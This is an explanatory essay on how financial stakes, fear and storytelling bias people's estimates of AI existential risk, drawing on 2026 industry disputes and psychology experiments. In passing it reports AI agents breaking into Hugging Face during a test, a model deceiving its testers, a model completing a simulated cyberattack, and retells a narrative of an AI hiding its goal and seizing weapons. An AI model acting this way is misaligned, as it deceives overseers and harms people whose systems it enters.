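# How incentives and stories distort beliefs about AI risk, and how to check your own judgement

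## What does it mean for a belief about AI risk to be distorted?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. The term covers harms already occurring, such as hacking by AI agents and AI-powered surveillance, as well as possible human extinction. Estimates of how likely the most extreme outcomes are differ enormously. Many people who give such estimates publicly gain something if others believe them, and their listeners often prefer one answer to another. These interests and preferences, along with familiar stories, can push beliefs about AI away from the evidence, towards either alarm or reassurance.

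This became a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and posted a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him, according to Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects ‘AI will end the world’ claim*. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics linked the warnings to the sales. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors, and that the companies want the money.

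In an interview reported by Mint, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that people warning about AI "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". But Huang had a stake in the calmer view, because Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and a slowdown would threaten its business. The same suspicion applies to Yann LeCun, the most eminent of the unworried researchers, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander (2026) pointed out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Critics with no company to protect can also have a convenient view. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argued that the response of left-leaning sceptics who dismissed the warnings fitted their existing assumptions too easily.

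If an incentive is anything a person gains or loses by holding or stating a belief, nearly everybody in the quarrel had one. Money is the plainest case, but status, attention, belonging and peace of mind count too. A person can have an incentive without having a distorted belief, though, and the people in the quarrel mostly failed to separate the two.

### Distortion without knowing the truth

A belief is distorted when it departs from what the holder's evidence supports, whether or not it is true. If someone decides that AI is harmless because she owns shares in an AI company, her belief is distorted even if it turns out to be true. An undistorted belief can also be false, because someone can weigh all the evidence available to him carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

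The most disputed beliefs concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe is called their p(doom). These figures need careful reading because people use them for different events and deadlines. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who stayed at Anthropic and publicly backed Coxon, put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next decade above 10%. Huang's "zero percent" was about the world ending in 2030. The two statements conflict less than the headlines suggested, since a catastrophe in 2035 would be compatible with both.

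Nobody knows how large the existential risk from AI is, but it is still possible to show that beliefs about it are distorted. Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand people the same ten pages about AI, then randomly gives half of them shares in an AI company and the other half the same value in cash. Everyone then states a p(doom). The shareholders average 5% and the others average 15% (the numbers are invented). Owning a share is not evidence about how dangerous AI is, and random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in what they knew beforehand. The evidence therefore supports the same figure for both groups. Because their averages are ten points apart, at least one group's average must be off by five points or more, whatever that figure is.

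The same test works on the way people hear about a risk. A narrative links events by cause and character, unlike a list of claims with probabilities. If readers who get a set of facts as a narrative come away with a different probability from readers who get the same facts as a list, the form has changed their estimate. In one well-known narrative, a machine acquires a goal nobody intended, hides it until the right moment, and then seizes laboratories and weapons. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) retells this story in order to attack it. Other narratives are soothing. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that OpenAI has compared AI to the car, which society made safe with seatbelts, speed limits and driving licences.

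This method can show that two groups' beliefs differ, but not which group's beliefs are distorted. It also works only if the factor that differs between the groups carries no information about the risk, which is usually not the case outside an experiment. Staff at an AI company, for example, have salaries and shares that outsiders lack, but they also work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observes. If they worry more than outsiders do, the cause could be what they earn, what they have seen, or the people they spend time with. Comparing the two groups' opinions won't separate these causes.

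A deeper objection is that the evidence supports no figure at all. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of AI killing humanity "completely unquantifiable" and treats the insiders' percentages as guesswork. This is a fair complaint against anyone who reads a p(doom) as a measurement. But if no number is warranted, then neither Huang's zero nor Hubinger's ten percent is justified, and a risk shouldn't be treated as negligible just because it can't be quantified. The test also still applies when there is no right number, because an opinion that changes with a person's shareholding depends on something other than the evidence.

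### Five explanations that people confuse

Critics who call a warning or a dismissal "self-serving" may be making any of several claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

Lying is stating what one believes to be false. Marx's charge would amount to an accusation of lying if the executives who warn of extinction privately thought the idea was nonsense, but there is decent evidence that they don't. Alexander documents that Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and while he had no job in the technology industry. Jacobin's headline calls the warnings a sales pitch, but even that article concedes that Coxon and Hubinger probably believe all they say. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon alleged nearly the reverse of lying about the danger, writing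 that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, they are insincere mainly in sounding less worried than they are.

Motivated reasoning means searching for and weighing evidence in ways that favour the conclusion you want. People who do this aren't lying, and they usually don't notice they're doing it. Suppose an engineer joined an AI company because she hopes the technology will cure diseases. She reads a study in which a model behaves well and quickly accepts it. She reads another in which a model deceives its testers and spends hours looking for flaws in the method. Each flaw she finds may be real, but she never looked for flaws in the study she liked, so she ends up more reassured than the two studies together would justify. Someone who has predicted disaster for ten years and would like to have been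 right can make the same mistake in the opposite direction.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by who speaks or which claims spread, and it can occur even if nobody reasons badly. In its article, Zeteo promised readers "9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". All nine may have thought hard and spoken honestly. But an editor looking for nine worried experts will find them, and could have found nine calm ones, so the list is a poor guide to what experts in general think. (Zeteo did publish Marx's sceptical essay within the week.) Audiences also affect which claims spread. Coxon's warning drew 142 million views on X, according to Axios, and a researcher who posted that he was staying in his job and felt fine about it would probably get far fewer.

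In selective reporting, a speaker tells the truth but chooses which truths to tell. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, accused Anthropic's leaders of something like this shortly before the company's shares went on sale. He said they publicly warn that recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems build their own successors, could cause human extinction, while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". The National, which reported the remark in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), got no immediate reply from Anthropic, and Tegmark campaigns against the company. If his account is right, both statements could still be accurate, since a technology can be dangerous to the world and profitable to its owner. But an investor who heard only about the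 advantage would be more reassured than one who heard both.

People can also get AI risk wrong without wanting any particular answer, which is honest error. Axios sketches a mid-career manager who uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and can't see what the fuss is about. If AI turns out to be as dangerous as its builders fear, the manager will have been wrong. But the manager's experience may support a modest view of AI, in which case the belief is false without being distorted. Honest error can also come from reasoning badly or beyond one's knowledge, and these mistakes may tend to overstate the risk. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has complained that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, and Talking Points Memo agrees. A programmer who has never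 worked in a biology laboratory could easily overestimate how much making a biological weapon depends on intelligence.

It helps to keep these apart because evidence of sincerity only answers the charge of lying. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt", and there is good evidence that he meant it. Alexander reckons that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. But a sincere person can still reason towards a conclusion he wants, and can become famous because his conclusion was the frightening one. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, says that the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", so proving that the warners are sincere wouldn't refute his claim.

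### Why the subject is prone to distortion

Reality often corrects distorted beliefs. A weather forecaster who shades her forecasts finds out the next day that they were wrong. With existential risk from AI, the correction comes late or never. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade and the second gives it 99.9%, so survival would barely favour one estimate over the other. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare them. Serazio recalls that leading researchers and executives demanded a moratorium on more powerful AI in March 2023, in language much like that of 2026. The three and a half years in between do little to refute the 2023 warning, though they may feel like a refutation, because a warning of profound risk doesn't specify a date.

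Evidence about nearer harms arrives sooner, but observers disagree about what it means. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. Big Technology described the episode as a glimpse of how a smarter system might treat people as obstacles. Marx says stories about "rogue" agents help generate press and impress investors.

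Deferring to experts doesn't solve this, because they disagree too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and a large minority gave less. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the methods behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio are alarmed, but LeCun isn't. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, judged some of what Coxon said to be true and some speculative, and told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. People also disagree about who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects to the assumption that the people making the technology must know best. Readers can therefore find a Turing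 Award winner who shares whichever view they prefer, and hold that view without feeling that they have ignored the science.

Developers have much of the best evidence. They have unreleased models and early data on systems that are months from completion, and Axios notes that they are often warning about progress the public and the government cannot see. Outsiders must therefore either rely on an interested party or do without the best-informed source. Independent inspection would help, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit outside evaluators. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz, whose organisation does such work, questioned whether evaluators would be able to investigate thoroughly and keep their independence. Until that is settled, a company's alarming claims are about as hard to check as its comforting ones.

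Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its seven founders' combined stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Nvidia, whose chief had spent September questioning the motives of people like Amodei, was among the companies that invested in Anthropic through a private placement alongside the sale. This much money gives many people a reason to care which beliefs about AI prevail, though it is less obvious which beliefs are most profitable. Big Technology argues that talk of extinction is terrible marketing because it invites pauses and regulation.

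A bad motive does not make a claim about AI risk false, whether the person making it profits from playing the risk up or down. Serazio thinks the warnings work as advertising, but grants in the same column that the risks can be real.

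## How do a person's interests change what they sincerely believe?

Nobody can believe something just because believing it would benefit them. An offer of a million dollars might persuade a sceptic to say that AI will destroy humanity, but it wouldn't make him believe it. If interests change sincere beliefs, they must do so less directly. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed several decades of psychology experiments and proposed how this happens.

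On her account, people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would satisfy a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find one. But wanting the conclusion affects what comes to mind, how hard they test what they find and, perhaps, when they stop looking.

In the simplest case, a person's interests affect what they remember. In one experiment, researchers led some people to see introversion as desirable and others extraversion, then asked them all for memories of their own behaviour. Those who saw introversion as desirable recalled more examples of their own introverted behaviour, and recalled them faster. Even if all their memories were genuine, together they could give a lopsided picture of the person.

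Kunda's work on caffeine shows how people's wishes affect the way they test evidence. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the danger as serious. In a later experiment, readers who had reason to dislike a caffeine study's result listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated them less sound. They could still tell the study's stronger parts from its weaker ones, but rated both lower.

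The idea about stopping comes from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues. They thought people follow much the same line of reasoning whatever they want to be true, but stop at different points along it. Kunda accepts that this can happen, but thinks a wish can also lead people to consider different evidence from the start.

People end up believing what they want only as far as they can justify it. Extraverts who had learned to admire introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still as far more extraverted than the introverts rated themselves. People therefore have more room to believe what they want when the evidence is ambiguous. Intelligence may not help much, because a clever person can construct better justifications. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) cites research in which the people who scored highest on tests of reflective thinking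 were the most prone to self-serving reasoning about climate change and gun control, though the least prone to it on neutral questions.

### A small model of the trade-off

The economists Bénabou and Tirole treat a belief as something like an economic good. A belief can be comforting, and it can be useful because confidence keeps people working on long projects and helps them convince others. People therefore trade some accuracy for comfort or usefulness, usually without realising it.

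A toy model makes the trade-off easier to see. (It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.) Let p be the probability of catastrophe that a person's evidence supports, and b the probability she ends up believing. Believing that the risk is high is unpleasant or unprofitable for her, and costs her s per unit of belief. Departing from the evidence costs her something too, and this cost grows with the square of the distance. She settles on the belief that minimises the total:

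total cost = s·b + (c/2)(b − p)²

At the minimum, raising b slightly would add exactly as much discomfort as it saved in inaccuracy. That happens when s = c(p − b), which gives:

b = p − s/c

If the evidence supports 20%, s is 0.03 and c is 0.5, she will believe 14%. The table compares this with complete honesty and complete denial.

| Belief (b) | Cost of believing the risk is high | Cost of departing from the evidence | Total |
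|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0060 | 0 | 0.0060 |
| 14% | 0.0042 | 0.0009 | 0.0051 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Denial is her worst option, because it takes her too far from what she can justify, but shading the figure a little suits her better than accepting it. If she benefits from alarm instead, s becomes negative and the same sum gives 26%. In either case, new evidence still changes her belief. If the evidence came to support 40%, the person who prefers reassurance would move from 14% to 34%, so someone with a stake in the answer can respond to every new finding and still be six points too low throughout.

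The size of the distortion depends heavily on c. If c were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same mild preference would take her from 20% down to 5%. Bénabou and Tirole argue that people distort beliefs more when being wrong does them little harm. The usual example is voting, since a single vote almost never decides an election. Existential risk from AI is similar for most people. A driver who wrongly believes that his brakes are fine may be hurt as a result, but if an accountant decides that the chance of extinction is 5% when her evidence supports 20%, her error has almost no effect on the danger and makes no difference to how she fares.

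This argument is weaker for the head of an AI company or a government minister, whose beliefs could affect what happens. Even then, most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people, so the person who made it could suffer much less than the public. Bénabou and Tirole also point out that a mistaken political opinion can harm the person who holds it in other ways, because it affects how they see themselves and how others see them.

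### Giving people a side at random

The model is based on the assumption that interests change beliefs. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning interests to people, as in the imagined experiment with shares in an AI company.

In 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues used a lawsuit over a traffic accident to test whether people's interests change what they believe. As Bénabou and Tirole describe it, pairs of people received the same case file and were randomly assigned to represent the plaintiff or the defendant. They bargained over a settlement, and delay cost them money. Each also privately predicted what outsiders would consider fair and how the judge had ruled, with a reward for accuracy. When people learned their side before reading the file, their predictions diverged widely and the bargaining often stalled or broke down. They disagreed much less when they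 learned their side after reading it.

The timing matters because everyone had a side by the time the bargaining began, but only some had one while they were reading. This fits Kunda's account, in which a wish influences belief by changing how people take in and weigh evidence.

The experiment had only 94 participants. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, put its effect at about one standard deviation (a measure of how much answers normally vary from person to person). That is very large for a psychology experiment. They also report that the effect was about half as big when other researchers repeated the experiment in 2019.

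Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory by studying debaters at four international competitions. Debaters were randomly assigned to argue for or against a motion and had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely it was that certain factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement was that more than 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

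The study covered 473 debaters and 19 motions. Before the debaters knew which side they would argue, those later assigned to propose and those assigned to oppose held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups were 7.2 percentage points apart on the facts, each leaning towards the answers that suited its case. They also differed by 5.9 points in their estimates of the proposing side's chance of winning in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. Adjudicators at the online events, who had no side to argue, gave factual answers about midway between the two groups, which suggests that each side had shifted by a similar amount.

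Hearing the opposing case for an hour did little to close the gaps between the two sides. Debaters could list more arguments for the other side afterwards, but the sides were still 5.1 points apart on the facts and 7.9 on who would win. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts, but were no less biased in their confidence about the result. The effect was weakest when debaters divided money between charities before the debate, as their assigned side had no clear influence on the split.

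Debaters' beliefs moved towards their assigned side partly because they spent their preparation time thinking mainly of arguments for it, and didn't fully allow for having done so. Lawyers, lobbyists and campaigners think of arguments for one side as part of their job. Sincerity may also make people more persuasive, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher scores. Schwardmann and van der Weele found something similar in an earlier experiment, which they summarise in *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). People who were told they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on an intelligence test became more confident that they had, and greater confidence made people more persuasive.

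These effects were real but modest, about a fifth of the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. The researchers suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because journals favour striking results and because laboratory studies use topics on which people are especially easy to sway. A reader who knew only the lawsuit experiment would expect far more distortion in ordinary life than the debaters showed.

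### Fear and wishful thinking

Besides wanting to win debates, people want to feel safe. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) tested whether fear of an unpleasant outcome makes people worse at recognising signs that it is coming. In the first of their five experiments, 60 people watched a striped patch flash on a screen and judged whether it leaned left or right. If it leaned in one of those directions, there was a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds. Participants could win money for a correct answer, but their answers had no effect on the shock.

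It made sense to report the direction as accurately as possible, but people were less likely to identify the patch correctly when it leaned in the dangerous direction, even though the researchers kept changing which direction that was. Later experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and found the same bias. The bias was greater when the pattern was harder to make out. The five experiments had 1,714 participants in total.

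Some of the results don't fit the economists' model. Engelmann and colleagues used a version with the same form as the one above, in which c combines the money lost by being wrong with the mental difficulty of believing against the evidence. The model implies that a larger reward for accuracy should reduce wishful thinking. In the first three experiments it didn't, even though some rewards were 200 times larger than others. With larger rewards, people took longer and reported concentrating harder, but were no more accurate. Larger potential losses made them more anxious but didn't produce a statistically significant increase in wishful thinking.

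Rewards did help in the fourth experiment, where people judged at their own pace whether a display held more red dots or more blue ones. Those who put in more effort for the larger reward became more accurate and less prone to wishful thinking. So an incentive to be accurate seems to help only when people can use it to improve their answer, such as by counting the dots. For AI risk, this makes the ambiguity of the evidence a better-supported reason to expect distorted beliefs than how little people personally lose by being wrong.

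Evidence for wishful thinking from other experiments is also weak. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study by Guy Mayraz in which people randomly assigned to be "farmers" or "bakers" forecast prices that suited their role. Engelmann and colleagues report that a later team failed to replicate this result and found apparent pessimism instead. Another researcher found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks. Most of these studies offered people something to gain, and when Engelmann and colleagues framed the money as a gain in their fifth experiment, the wishful thinking disappeared and people became pessimistic. Wishful thinking may require a threat, though the evidence for this explanation comes largely from their own experiments.

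### When apparent bias is reasonable

An older objection to the idea that interests change beliefs is that people who reject evidence they dislike may simply be using what they already believe. Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a prior probability in the light of new evidence, sometimes requires this.

Take two people reading a study in which an AI model deceives its testers. Both start by assuming a 30% chance that any such study is flawed, and that a flawed study is equally likely to report deception or honesty whatever the truth. A sound study always gets the right answer. The first reader already thought it 80% likely that the model would deceive, and the second thought it 10% likely. By Bayes' rule, the first should now put the chance that the study is flawed at about 21%, and the second at about 68%. The second reader will look much harder for mistakes, and is right to do so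 given where he started, even if he has no wish for AI to be safe. (These numbers are invented too.)

This reply undermines some well-known results. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found more fault with the study that contradicted them, but they had different beliefs to begin with. So did smokers who doubted the Surgeon General's report on smoking. Other research suggests that people absorb good news about their future more readily than bad news, but critics argue that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the same pattern.

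The objection is much weaker when chance determines a person's interest. The debaters had no reason to know more about one side of a motion before they learned which side they would argue. In the shock experiment, the dangerous direction was no evidence of which way the patch leaned. Kunda made the same argument in 1990 and concluded that prior beliefs could not explain everything. A prior can itself come from years of selective reading, so a person could update it correctly and still hold a distorted belief.

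Outside an experiment, though, it is very hard to tell whether someone rejects a worrying study because of a strong prior or because of a wish, since both can lead to the same conclusion and differ only in how the person reached it. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, had this problem even with AI systems whose every command could be inspected. Yang gave four AI agents identical invented medical data, labelled as being about alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed exposure. The agents were most likely to conclude that the exposure caused throat cancer when the label was alcohol, as their prior beliefs would suggest. Yang found strong evidence that those beliefs influenced the conclusions, but only suggestive evidence that the agents had searched selectively to protect them. Nobody has a comparable record of how Dario Amodei or Jensen Huang reached his opinion.

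### What happens inside organisations

Much of what the public hears about AI comes from organisations, and an organisation's output can favour its interests even if its members' beliefs don't. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. A review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, compared drug and device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The manufacturer-funded studies more often reported favourable results and conclusions. But a company could achieve that by comparing its product with a weak treatment or by not publishing unfavourable results, so the pattern doesn't prove that any researcher's beliefs changed.

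Beliefs can also spread within an organisation. Bénabou and Tirole quote the investigation that followed the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which found that NASA staff had reinterpreted signs of trouble as acceptable. They argue that denial becomes contagious when other people's denial makes a bad situation worse. If colleagues ignore a warning, disaster becomes more likely and more painful to think about, so each person has more reason to ignore it too. The economists expect this most in groups whose members share the same fate and can't easily leave, and where the feared event is rare but terrible.

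An AI company fits parts of that description. Employees who hold its shares have a common stake, and the catastrophe that some of them fear would be unprecedented. But employees can leave, as Jacob Coxon did, and several AI companies openly discuss the danger of their work, unlike NASA's managers. The comparison with NASA is a hypothesis without evidence from inside the companies.

### How much of this applies to AI risk

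None of these experiments measured anyone's p(doom), but the conditions that allow distortion are also present in the debate about AI risk. Evidence about existential risk from AI is ambiguous, and many people already have a side when they interpret it. Some spend their working lives preparing one side of the argument, as the debaters did for 15 minutes. There is no obvious reason to think they would be less prone to distortion because the subject is AI.

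The direction of the distortion is harder to predict. People who behave like the participants in the shock experiment would underrate a catastrophe because it frightens them. The wish to persuade can push beliefs either way, depending on what the person is arguing for. Someone who fears extinction and campaigns against it could be pushed to underrate the risk by fear and to overrate it by the wish to persuade, and the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Group loyalty and the avoidance of unwelcome information make the direction even harder to predict.

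We can't assume these effects would be the same size in AI researchers. Debaters were assigned a side at random and kept it for about an hour. An AI researcher chooses her employer, often because of what she already believes, and may stay for ten years. The longer stay could make the distortion larger, but because she chose the job, more of the difference between her beliefs and an outsider's was there before she had any interest. The debaters were also judging statements they thought about as likely to be true as false, and each side moved by three or four percentage points. A shift of that size would hardly matter to someone whose p(doom) was 50%, but it could reduce an estimate of 3% to zero or double it.

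## What do AI companies gain by calling their products dangerous or safe?

An AI company has a stake in what people believe about AI risk, because customers, investors and lawmakers act on those beliefs. Calling its product dangerous could benefit a company in several ways, but it may also frighten off buyers, help people who sue the company and invite regulation. Critics of the companies usually assume that the benefits outweigh the harms. To judge whether they do, we have to look at what the companies have done as well as what they have said.

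### Three accusations against the warnings

Alexander thinks the critics are wrong, but his essay usefully separates three accusations that they often run together.

Calling a product dangerous can advertise its power. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts, and so spreads, a company's inflated claims about its product's power. His main targets were writers and academics who believed technology companies' boasts and repeated them with fear instead of excitement. Critics of AI companies go further, accusing the companies of making the frightening claims themselves. Serazio explains that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with your work emails. This strategy works only if buyers or investors conclude that a dangerous product is worth having and want it more than they fear it.

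Critics also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or some of its firms, shapes the rules for its own benefit. This usually works through fixed costs, which are harder for small firms to bear. Suppose, for illustration, that a law required safety audits costing $50 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so the expense would barely affect it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have to close. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Los Angeles Times that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar accusation in 2023, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang raised it on a podcast, according to Hindustan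 Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*.

The remaining accusation is that talk of distant danger distracts from present harm. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the Los Angeles Times that talk of existential risk was pushing aside dangers that exist today, such as military systems that already kill people. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies have found a better method, which is to make discrimination and deepfakes look small by talking about a possible catastrophe. Distraction works this way only if attention is scarce, so that a lawmaker who worries about extinction has less time for anything else.

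The accusations of capture and distraction are harder to combine than critics tend to notice. A company seeking capture wants lawmakers frightened enough to pass demanding rules. In Kayser-Bril's account of distraction, the companies wanted to avoid such rules, and he complains that European leaders praised voluntary ones. A company might want strict rules on one subject and none on another, but the same piece of evidence often can't support both accusations.

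### Why a company might prefer to reassure

The incentive to play risk down is more familiar because most industries have it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that in January 2026 Huang, Nvidia's CEO, said pessimistic messages were scaring people away from investing in AI, including investment that would make it safer. He also said that no company should ask a government for more AI regulation and that the motives of those who did were "deeply conflicted". By September he was calling fears of extinction a "distraction", according to Ruberry (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*.

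Huang was not a neutral judge of other people's motives. Nvidia wanted to sell advanced chips to countries such as China, and in 2025 it had clashed with Anthropic, which wanted tighter American controls on those exports. In July 2026 Huang suggested that some companies' warnings about China might be meant to shape regulation in their favour. The News' *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* reported that remark alongside Nvidia's own interest in the Chinese market. His suspicion could be correct, but he was also lobbying over the export controls.

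Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has offered a fuller argument for letting AI companies regulate themselves. In August 2026 he wrote that he was puzzled that people who expected AI to make most of humanity irrelevant were in a hurry to build it, as Globes' *מארק צוקרברג לא מאמין בתחזית אבדון הבינה המלאכותית* reported. He also rejected the idea that safety required concentrating AI in a few hands. In September he opposed a coordinated slowdown, arguing that companies had enough reason to be careful because customers wouldn't want agents that ignored their instructions and companies were liable for harm, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

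This argument works best for harms that customers notice and courts can award damages for. A company whose chatbot deletes a client's files will lose the client. But no court could make a company pay for human extinction. A company that took a small chance of causing it would keep all the profit, while everyone else carried nearly all the risk. Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest in the conclusion, because Meta planned to resume publishing advanced models for anyone to use, and strict safety rules could prevent that.

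Liability can also discourage companies from speaking openly about risks. A company that has publicly called its product dangerous will struggle to argue in court that it couldn't have known. In early 2026, Meta and YouTube were fighting claims that they had designed addictive products, and Kayser-Bril notes that their experts called the evidence too weak to blame the products. From the tobacco comparison, we would expect this of a company facing liability for harm. The AI companies' warnings about extinction don't fit this pattern, and Kayser-Bril recognises this, pointing out that even the nuclear power industry always minimised the chance or size of a catastrophe.

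Investors have pushed in the same direction. The Los Angeles Times reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology, dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Other investors may dislike a company that puts anything ahead of their returns. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a wider purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value its shares less for this reason.

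Whether a warning pays overall depends on how large these effects are. As an invented example, suppose a company is worth $1 trillion if governments leave it alone and $500 billion under a strict law, and the chance of such a law is 10%. Its expected value is $950 billion. A dramatic warning persuades investors that the company's technology is more powerful, which adds 5% to both values, but it also makes the law more likely. If the chance of the law rises to 15%, the company's expected value rises to about $971 billion. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected value falls to $945 billion. Nobody has measured the real numbers, so anyone who says that warnings are obviously profitable or obviously ruinous is guessing.

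A company can partly avoid this trade-off by calling AI in general dangerous and its own AI safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei said that businesses want models they can control and understand, so Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI. If he's right, a careful company gains when people fear AI, as long as they mostly fear its competitors' AI.

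### GPT-2, the model that OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any piece of text, but released only a much smaller version of it. The company said that people might use the full version to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Some researchers complained that OpenAI was seeking publicity while denying them the means to check its claims.

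Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students published their own copy of the full model, and in November OpenAI published the original, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 now looks weak, and the episode has become a standard example of a false alarm.

The charge that AI companies' warnings are advertising partly fits OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Withholding the model probably got OpenAI far more attention than releasing it would have, at a time when it needed money. OpenAI created a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But there is no evidence that the warning persuaded Microsoft to invest, and OpenAI's stated fears, spam and fake news, were fairly modest. It also presented the delay partly as practice for handling stronger models later.

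Alexander writes that Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. According to Alexander, Amodei led a safety faction that usually lost to a business-minded one under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. If talk of danger had been a sales technique, the business faction would probably have been keenest on it. Alexander is plainly on Amodei's side, and a faction that dislikes caution could still enjoy the publicity, but his account makes honest error a better explanation of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 than a marketing plan.

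### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later, in April 2026, Anthropic made a similar decision when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that it said was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had comparable tools. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for the same customers and had faced the same accusation over GPT-2.

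This time an outsider could test the claim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, had Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company's computer network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no model the institute had tested before had completed it. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

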